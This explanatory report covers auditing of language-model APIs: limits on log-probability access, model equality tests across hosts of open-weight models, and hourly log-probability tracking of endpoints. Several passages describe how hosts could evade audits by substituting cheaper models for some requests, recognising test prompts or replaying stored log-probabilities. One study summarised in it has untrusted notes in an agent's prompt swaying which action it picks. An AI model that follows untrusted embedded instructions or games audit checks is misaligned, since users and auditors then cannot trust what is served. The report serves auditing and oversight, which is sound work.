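OpenAI's reference page for chat requests allows up to 20 log-probabilities per position, for output tokens only. Whether a request succeeds depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company tells developers to remove all log-probability settings unless they switch reasoning off, which some models do not allow:

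| Model | Can users switch reasoning off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. The model also rejects custom values for temperature and top-p, so an auditor who uses sampling instead has to accept OpenAI's settings. The November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log-probabilities.

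The API may not deliver what OpenAI's documentation permits for the three models that can run without reasoning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user eventually got 20 log-probabilities per token from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still caused a server error. Even when a request succeeds, the log-probabilities describe the model only with reasoning off.

Older models give more access to log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues obtained them from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in 2025, and OpenAI's reference page still lists both models without a shutdown date. But OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4, the model in the dialect study, on 23 October 2026. Auditors who depend on log-probabilities can therefore end up studying models that fewer and fewer people use.

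The broadest count across providers dates from late 2025, when Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter and got valid replies from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them.

| Provider | Log-probabilities per token |
|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 5 |
| Azure | 5 |
| xAI | 8 |
| Other providers that returned any | 20 |

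The 164 endpoints included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models and many open-weight models, among them versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. The count weights rarely used and popular endpoints equally, so it does not measure the share of AI use that auditors could examine this way. Access can also depend on the route a request takes. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, while its own API still accepted requests for a single token.

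The figure is also a year old, and OpenAI's newest models suggest that the situation has worsened for closed models. The 2024 extraction papers don't explain why, since OpenAI could let GPT-6 Astra return its top 20 log-probabilities without letting users apply a bias to them. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for the restriction, but one possible motive is to make the model harder to imitate.

### What auditors can no longer measure

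Two audits from 2026 show what auditors lose under these limits. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which information determines the actions of AI agents, models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt contains Alice's address from a trusted directory, along with an outdated record and an untrusted note that name other recipients. The agent may choose the right address and still be sensitive to the note, which could mislead it if the directory were unavailable.

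To detect this, the researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the correct action, such as Alice's address, in different versions of the prompt. For the tokens of the correct action, with probabilities *q*, the score is the sum of their log-odds:

$$v=\sum_t \log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

If an address has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is log 9 plus log 4, or about 3.58. An auditor needs prompt scoring to calculate this.

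Adding a false lead lowered the score by 2.08 on average when the prompt marked the lead as trusted, and by 1.10 when the prompt marked the same lead as untrusted. If the whole drop fell on one token, its odds would fall to about an eighth of their former value in the trusted case and a third in the untrusted one. The models therefore paid attention to the label, but untrusted information still had a large effect. The actions they wrote differed between the trusted and untrusted versions in only 5.4% of cases, so an auditor comparing the text would have seen no difference in the other 94.6%. (The researchers designed the tasks as a stress test, so these are not rates for everyday use.)

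Liao and colleagues also scored the correct action with every combination of eight pieces of information, which makes 256 prompts for each of 1,350 tool choices and tool settings. That is about 346,000 scores per model, and each takes one pass through an open-weight model. Sampling 100 replies per prompt instead would require almost 35 million replies.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers had to use a forced-choice test instead of token scores, with the model picking from a fixed set of answers. The test separated high from low cases for GPT-4o mini but not for GPT-4o. Without token scores, one cannot tell whether GPT-4o behaves differently or the test was too crude to detect the effect.

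The methods in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) have no such substitute. They test whether a developer trained a model on particular documents, which matters to publishers, patients and anyone checking whether a model has seen the answers to a test. Models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it, so the auditor supplies a document and examines the probability the model assigns to each token.

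One of their measures, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens. Suppose a five-token sentence has log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −9.0 and −0.4. If the model had seen the sentence in training, the fourth value might be −4.0 instead. The average over all five tokens would then rise from −2 to −1, while the average over the least predictable 20%, here a single token, would rise from −9 to −4.

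An API that returns log-probabilities only for output tokens cannot supply these numbers, because the document is in the prompt. Even if the API covered prompt tokens, a top-20 list would often omit the ones that matter most to Min-K%. A token with a log-probability of −9 has a probability of about 0.01%, which is often too low to make the list. Another measure in the study, Min-K%++, needs the full distribution over the vocabulary or summary statistics from it.

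Niu and colleagues call this black-box access because the auditor does not see the weights, although by Casper and colleagues' definitions it is grey-box. They tested their framework on books, scientific papers, synthetic text and medical questions. For the papers, they used Pythia models, whose training data are public. For the synthetic and medical texts, they trained the models themselves. In both cases, they knew which documents the models had seen. The book test is less reliable because it infers this from publication dates. It treats 105 books published by 2021 as training data and 60 published in 2023 as unseen, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from the books' age.

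Token scoring would not be enough. The auditor also needs similar documents that the model has definitely not seen, to establish how predictable such texts normally are, and a small set of documents known to be in or out of the training data, to learn how to combine the measures. Niu and colleagues suggest that developers could help identify these documents. A publisher testing GPT-6 Astra this way would probably need OpenAI to provide both the probabilities and some information about the training data.

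## Testing whether hosts serve the same open-weight model

A publisher auditing GPT-6 Astra has no copy of the model to compare with the API. Auditors of an open-weight model can run the developer's weights themselves and compare the results with those from its hosts, the companies that run the model on their own hardware and sell access to it. A popular model may have a dozen or more hosts, all offering it under the same name.

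### What can differ under one name

Many hosts save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This slightly changes the probabilities the model computes. A host could also serve a smaller model, a further-trained one, or one that watermarks its output with a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies the text as machine-made.

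Other differences come from the software around the weights. The default chat template for Llama 3.1 puts the current date in the prompt. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the prompt lengths that hosts reported with the lengths they computed themselves and found that the hosts were using the older Llama 3 template, which has no date. Together AI, one of the hosts, switched to the dated template in October 2024, which changed the model's input but not its name.

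A host's default settings can also affect the output. For example, the host chooses the temperature if the customer leaves it unset. Limits on input and output length can cut off long documents or chains of reasoning. The host also needs a parser, a program that picks out the tool calls in the model's text. When the parser fails, the customer may see no tool call even though the model wrote one.

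### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao and colleagues' method needs only text from the host. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to the reference model, collects several replies from each, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=E[k(y,y')]+E[k(z,z')]-2\,E[k(y,z)]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two replies from the reference *P*, *z* and *z′* are two replies from the endpoint *Q*, and *k* measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The statistic adds the average similarity among *P*'s replies to the average similarity among *Q*'s, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. It is zero if the two sources are identical. The researchers had the most success using the Hamming kernel for *k*, which counts the positions where two replies have the same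 token.

Suppose an auditor collects three replies of three tokens each:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| a cold day | the cold day |
| a cold night | the cold day |
| a warm day | the cold night |

The three pairs of reference replies match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The three pairs of endpoint replies match in 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.33. The nine pairs of one reference reply and one endpoint reply have 11 matches in all, an average of 1.22. The MMD is 1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.22, or 1.56.

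The auditor can check whether 1.56 is large by shuffling the labels. There are ten ways to divide six replies into two groups of three. The real division gives 1.56, four others give 0.44 and five give −0.67. An estimate from a small sample can be negative, although the true value cannot. If the labels made no difference, the real division would give the highest value one time in ten. The p-value is therefore 0.1, and the auditor cannot reject equality at the 5% level without more samples.

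The Hamming kernel reflects only how often each token appears at each position, so it can't distinguish a model that splits its answers evenly between "hot day" and "cold night" from one that splits them evenly between "hot night" and "cold day". Gao and colleagues accepted this limitation because the kernel needed far fewer samples than the alternatives for most of the changes they tested.

### How often the test works

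The researchers first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts asking a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per prompt and 50 tokens per reply. The test's median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | 4-bit version detected | 8-bit version detected | Watermark detected |
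|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 6% or 8% is close to useless. Replacing the whole model was much easier to detect. Comparing characters instead of tokens makes detection harder, but the researchers still detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where the test's power was about 75%.

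In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven did:

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
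| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. The replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they were less varied. Either a different model or the original weights run at a lower temperature could explain this.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed that it quantised models, which fits the tests' low power to detect some 8-bit versions. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

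### Hosts that try to hide a substitution

A host that wants to deceive auditors can do more than quantise. It can send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how the common audit methods hold up:

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Training a classifier to recognise a model's style | 49–52% accuracy in telling 8-bit versions from originals, where guessing gives 50% |
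| Asking the model what it is | Models rarely know their size or precision, and a system prompt can give them a false name |
| MMD test | No better than chance once the host uses the 8-bit version for only 20% of requests |
| Benchmark scores | Differences between original and 8-bit versions are mostly within the noise |
| Comparing greedy replies word for word | Honest hosts fail too: no reply to 100 prompts matched exactly |
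| Comparing log-probabilities | Sensitive to small changes, but many hosts return none |

A version of a model that is cheaper to run can even score higher on a benchmark than the original. The 8-bit Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.6% for the original.

Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest of the software methods where hosts return them, although a host could return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit. (The next section covers a test that needs the log-probability of just one token.)

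How reliably a test detects randomised substitution depends on the prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model. With prompts that allow many different answers, the test flagged 42% of that version's replies. At that rate, about 72 queries would be enough to catch a host that diverts one request in ten to that version. With more predictable prompts, the test flagged 6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate.

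### One reply per prompt

The MMD test sends each prompt to the host several times, which the host could notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and use ordinary questions from real chat logs. They generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own copy of the model, which also supplies all the probabilities they need.

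One test scores each reply by how the reference model ranks its tokens. The model's most likely token at each position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks, so a reply with ranks 1, 1 and 8 scores 0.693. If the host's reply scores higher than 90 of 100 replies from the reference model, it gets a value of 0.90. If the host is running the same model, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. A cluster at either end suggests a different model or different settings.

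With 100 queries to the host, this test was usually more powerful than MMD. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's detection rate as the share of substituted requests varied from none to all. For 4-bit Gemma 2 9B, this test averaged 0.39 and MMD averaged 0.21. For 4-bit Mistral 7B, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. No test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

The two tests mostly agreed on live endpoints. Both found that Llama 3.2 3B differed at the hosts Nebius and Novita. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face, where MMD flagged every trial and the rank test flagged 19%. The host omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged 21% of trials.

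Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a host that knows how the test works. Such a host could use the real model for the prompts most likely to reveal a substitution.

### Trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues see trusted execution environments as the most robust way to verify a served model. These are isolated areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly read or alter. The hardware produces a signed record of the software and weights it has loaded, which the customer compares with published fingerprints of the correct files.

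When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100, the protected version was modestly slower. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to return the first token. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%.

The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the host. The host also has to agree to provide the records, and someone has to publish the fingerprints. The records show only which files the host loaded. If the approved files include a faulty chat template, the check will pass even though the model will perform badly.

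### gpt-oss in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025. Within days, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had compared the model's hosts on AIME, an American mathematics competition, running the test 32 times at each host. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3%, Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

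The two lowest scores had different explanations. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models and advertises them as compressed. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had used an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's reasoning-effort setting, so Artificial Analysis's requests for high effort all ran at medium. A customer could not have detected this problem by comparing only the weights.

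The model was also unusually easy to host incorrectly. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), a guide for hosts on OpenAI's developer site, explains that the model uses a new conversation format and that hosts have to pass its earlier reasoning back to it after each tool call. OpenAI also published most of the weights in a 4-bit format that existing software often did not support. The guide includes a short test of tool calls and also recommends running full benchmarks.

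By 20 August, Azure and Groq had risen to 93.3%. Amazon had fallen to 80.0%, and Google Vertex, new to the chart, scored 83.3%.

### Tool calls in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, began checking hosts itself after complaints about tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. One score, called F1, measures how closely the two agree on when to call a tool. The other is the share of tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results for the September version of K2, tested in November 2025:

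| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 76% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

Perfect agreement is impossible because the replies are random. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own API, the average agreement was 84%, so it accepts anything above 80%.

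vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how the right weights can fail such a test. An engineer's first run of K2 produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM did not pass on a template setting, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
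- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template copied the list's programming code into the prompt.
- The parser expected tool names in one exact format and threw away calls that differed slightly. Moonshot's own API avoids most of these cases by correcting the names in earlier messages before the model sees them.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining 318 failures were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents these with a program called the Enforcer, which masks the forbidden tokens as the model generates output. The company's 100% score therefore reflects both the model and the Enforcer, and a host running the same weights without such a program could score 76%.

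Groq and OpenRouter also responded. In a forum thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq's staff said that their parser now detected more failed tool calls and returned an error so that customers could try again. OpenRouter began sending requests that involve tools to the hosts with the best records, as Clark (2025) announced in *Provider Variance*. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, a later version re-evaluates the hosts about every five minutes. An auditor who uses OpenRouter without naming a host may therefore test several hosts without noticing.

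Moonshot later replaced its verifier with a broader one, released alongside Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong decoding settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. The new verifier checks these settings before it runs any benchmarks, and Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons.

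### Checks in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts regularly in August. It runs the official weights on its own hardware and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy from that run. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests, covering tool calls, difficult questions and long documents.

Hosts still differed in the August results. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on difficult questions, because they cut the model off while it was still reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched the reference.

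By late 2026, ten of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored at least 97% of the reference. The order had changed considerably since the previous year:

| Host | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Share of reference accuracy, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
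| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

The last column measures different abilities from the other two, so Together AI's hosting has not necessarily become worse. It may always have had trouble with tool calls or long documents, which AIME does not test. Differences of a few points can also be noise, as Amazon's 104% suggests.

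### What a difference proves about intent

A failed test shows that an endpoint's output differs from the auditor's reference. The cause may be a deliberate substitution, but the cases above also include outdated software, a missing space and a broken template. The auditor's reference can be wrong too. If Gao and colleagues had used the default Llama 3.1 template, they might have flagged hosts just for leaving out the date. Cai and colleagues warn that even reputable hosts can produce large MMD values because their software differs.

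An auditor would need evidence of deception that is hard to explain by accident, such as a host giving better answers to known test questions than to similar new ones. The pattern across models can also help. *KBF* (2026) examined 11 relay platforms, which resell access to other companies' models, and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 claimed to serve Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the study, while DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on every platform that offered it. Ordinary bugs would probably not cluster in the models that are most profitable to replace, but this evidence is circumstantial.

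These cases would be easier to judge if hosts disclosed how they run the model. In 2024, only two of the nine hosts that Gao and colleagues tested had announced any changes that could affect the output. If a host states its precision, template and default settings, an auditor can reproduce them, and the host will find it much harder to excuse any difference that remains.

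## Tracking 189 endpoints by one token's log-probabilities

The tests in the previous section compare a host's output with the developer's published weights, so auditors can't use them on closed models. But auditors can compare an endpoint's current output with its earlier output. A regulator who has assessed a model, for example, may want to know whether the API still serves it.

Chauvin and colleagues made this comparison cheap enough to run every hour. They send the prompt "x", request a single token of output and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request many times and test whether these values have changed by more than their normal fluctuation. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model, but the method works only on the minority of endpoints that return log-probabilities.

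### Why identical requests return different numbers

Log-probabilities vary between identical requests, so the auditor cannot simply compare two responses and look for any difference. When the researchers sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. Random sampling does not explain this, because the log-probabilities are computed before the software draws a token.

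The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the programs running on the chip divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. A busier server therefore produces slightly different logits for the same prompt. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a user can't see or control who else is using the server.

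Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. They send each token through only some of their components, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of components can depend on the other requests in the batch. Successive requests may also go to different types of GPU.

These small differences can change the text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* warns that in reasoning models, such an early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

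### The test statistic

Since the numbers fluctuate, Chauvin and colleagues treat each log-probability as a random draw and compare averages. The auditor collects *N* responses from each of two periods and calculates every token's average log-probability in each period. The statistic is the average distance between the two:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

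Here *n* is the number of different tokens in all the responses, and *ā* is a token's average log-probability in the first or second period. If a token is missing from a response's top-k list, the researchers assign it the lowest log-probability listed, the highest value it could have.

Suppose an API returns only the top two tokens, and an auditor has four responses from last week and four from this week. "Hello" comes first every time, but "It" has replaced "X" in second place:

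| Token | Last week | This week | Average last week | Average this week | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.48, −0.50, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.68, −0.70, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| X | −1.48, −1.50, −1.50, −1.52 | missing; filled in from "It" | −1.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| It | missing; filled in from "X" | −1.18, −1.20, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |

The statistic is 0.80/3, or about 0.27. The filled-in values make "X" look more likely this week, although its real probability has fallen from about 22% to at most 20%, the share left after "Hello" and "It". Filling in values does not bias the test towards false alarms, because the same rule applies to both weeks. It matters less with a list of 20 tokens, since the lowest value listed is usually much lower.

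To find out whether 0.27 is large, the auditor shuffles the labels, as in model equality testing. There are 70 ways to assign eight responses to two weeks of four. Only the real assignment and the same split with the weeks swapped give a value as high as 0.27, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The auditor concludes at the 5% level that the endpoint has changed.

### The TinyChange benchmark

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change each audit method can detect. It contains 58 altered variants of one model. Some were trained further for between 1 and 512 steps, each on a single real conversation, either by adjusting all the weights or by using LoRA. For other variants, the researchers deleted between 0.1% and 100% of the weights or added random noise to all of them.

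The researchers applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants. To imitate a busy server, they processed the test prompts in batches with random user requests. They then compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each version of the model.

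The score is the AUC, the chance that comparing a model with an altered version of it gives a larger statistic than comparing the model with itself. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
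| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Tracking log-probabilities is far cheaper, but its advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the intervals overlap. The yearly costs use GPT-4.1's prices and assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour, so collecting ten responses on each side takes 20 hours. An auditor who wanted ten new responses every hour would still pay only about $1.40 a year.

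Log-probability tracking was the best at detecting small changes. To reach an AUC of 0.9, taken here as reliable detection, model equality testing needed half of the weights to be deleted, the algebra questions needed one-sixteenth, and log-probability tracking needed at most one in 1,024. Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Longer prompts made little difference, with the AUC varying by only about one percentage point across 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens.

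TinyChange does not include quantisation or changes to the system prompt, so the AUC of 0.915 does not measure how reliably the method would detect them. Both should alter the first token's probabilities.

### Why LoRA is harder to detect

All three methods struggled with LoRA. It leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to some of them, which changes the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. For the smallest Qwen model, the researchers measured the distance between the original weights and the new ones:

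| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the model about as far as one ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues explain this by LoRA's restricted form. The correction to each weight matrix can use only a few independent directions, eight in this experiment, so at best it approximates the full update. The closest approximation with *k* directions has the size:

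$$\lVert A_k\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}$$

Here the *σ*s are the sizes of the full update in its independent directions, from largest to smallest. The approximation is smaller than the full update because it leaves out the remaining directions.

This explanation is correct but leaves most of the gap unexplained. If a full update were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, keeping eight would shrink it by a factor of √(1,000/8), or about 11. A less even spread would shrink it less. The measured gap after one step is a factor of about 3,000.

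The training settings probably explain much of the rest. The researchers applied LoRA only to the model's attention layers and used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, whereas developers usually choose a higher one for LoRA. Commercial LoRA updates may therefore be easier to detect than those in TinyChange.

### Four months of hourly queries

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers. They sent hourly queries for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They did not track every endpoint for the whole period, so the observations total 42.8 endpoint-years, or a little under three months per endpoint on average.

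Hourly tests over 42.8 years involve about 375,000 comparisons, so an ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce almost 19,000 alarms even if no endpoint had changed. The researchers therefore set a much stricter rule. Each hour, they calculated *S* for two neighbouring sets of 24 hourly responses. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

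| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of observation | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
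| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Open-weight endpoints also had a higher rate, about 1.1 changes per year compared with 0.3 for closed endpoints, counting Azure, OpenAI and xAI as the providers of closed models. Much of the difference comes from OpenAI, which had no alarms in 6.9 years of observation, though this is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per year. Azure and xAI together had three alarms in 4.4 years, or about 0.7 per year.

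Still, the result undermines the assumption that an open-weight model is stable because its weights are public.

The researchers wrote to some providers in June and July 2025 about changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

### What caused the alarms

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, so we don't know how many alarms were correct or how many changes the study missed. It probably missed many. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical listed token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, and the subtle changes in TinyChange could easily fall below that. The rule is also less sensitive to brief changes. A change that lasted six hours would fill only a quarter of a 24-hour set, so it would need to shift the log-probabilities by about 4 to trigger an alarm.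 The benchmark's sensitivity therefore does not apply to the field study, and 37 is better read as a count of large, lasting changes.

Random fluctuation is unlikely to cause alarms this strong, but a harmless change can. One Chutes endpoint triggered an alarm when the names of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, and the model was probably the same.

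A later monitoring project did get an explanation from a provider. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with earlier ones. When the system raised an alarm about the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware suppliers.

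The same system flagged DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 almost every time it checked in November 2025, but it never flagged Moonshot's own endpoint. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that a host may spread requests over different kinds of hardware, which makes it hard to tell whether the model keeps changing or only the hardware varies.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects the output, whatever its cause, because such changes can make research impossible to reproduce. That is a reasonable standard, although neither an alarm nor a failed equality test proves intent. The researchers recommend using their method to decide when to run a more expensive audit, which could look for the cause.

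Even a real model change may not break any promise, because some names are aliases that providers deliberately point to newer models over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Auditors therefore need to check whether a name refers to a fixed version. Even a fixed name doesn't prove which model is being served, and none of the nine developers in the study published enough information for an outsider to verify that an API was serving the model described in its safety evaluation.

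### Recognising and blocking the queries

A provider could hide a change by recognising the prompt "x" and answering it from the old model, or by storing the old log-probabilities and returning them. Both would be easy for a single published prompt. An auditor can instead use several short, secret prompts, since the choice of prompt hardly affects accuracy. The provider would then have to recognise or store answers to a much larger set of short prompts, and any inconsistency between those answers could expose the deception. Abraham and Bucknall also recommend changing test prompts regularly or giving trusted auditors private ones, but they expect this only to reduce the problem.

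Providers can also refuse the requests. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output. The error message referred to the "max_output_tokens" setting.

This looks more like a side effect than an attempt to stop monitoring. *Create a model response*, OpenAI's documentation for one of its interfaces, gives 16 as the minimum for a setting of the same name, while OpenRouter's general documentation allows limits as low as 1. OpenRouter may have started sending these requests through that interface. Even if the model used all 16 tokens every time, hourly monitoring would cost only about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14.

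Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that either restrict benchmarking directly or could be read as restricting it because they forbid using the service to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

### Tracking changes without log-probabilities

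*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the first token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

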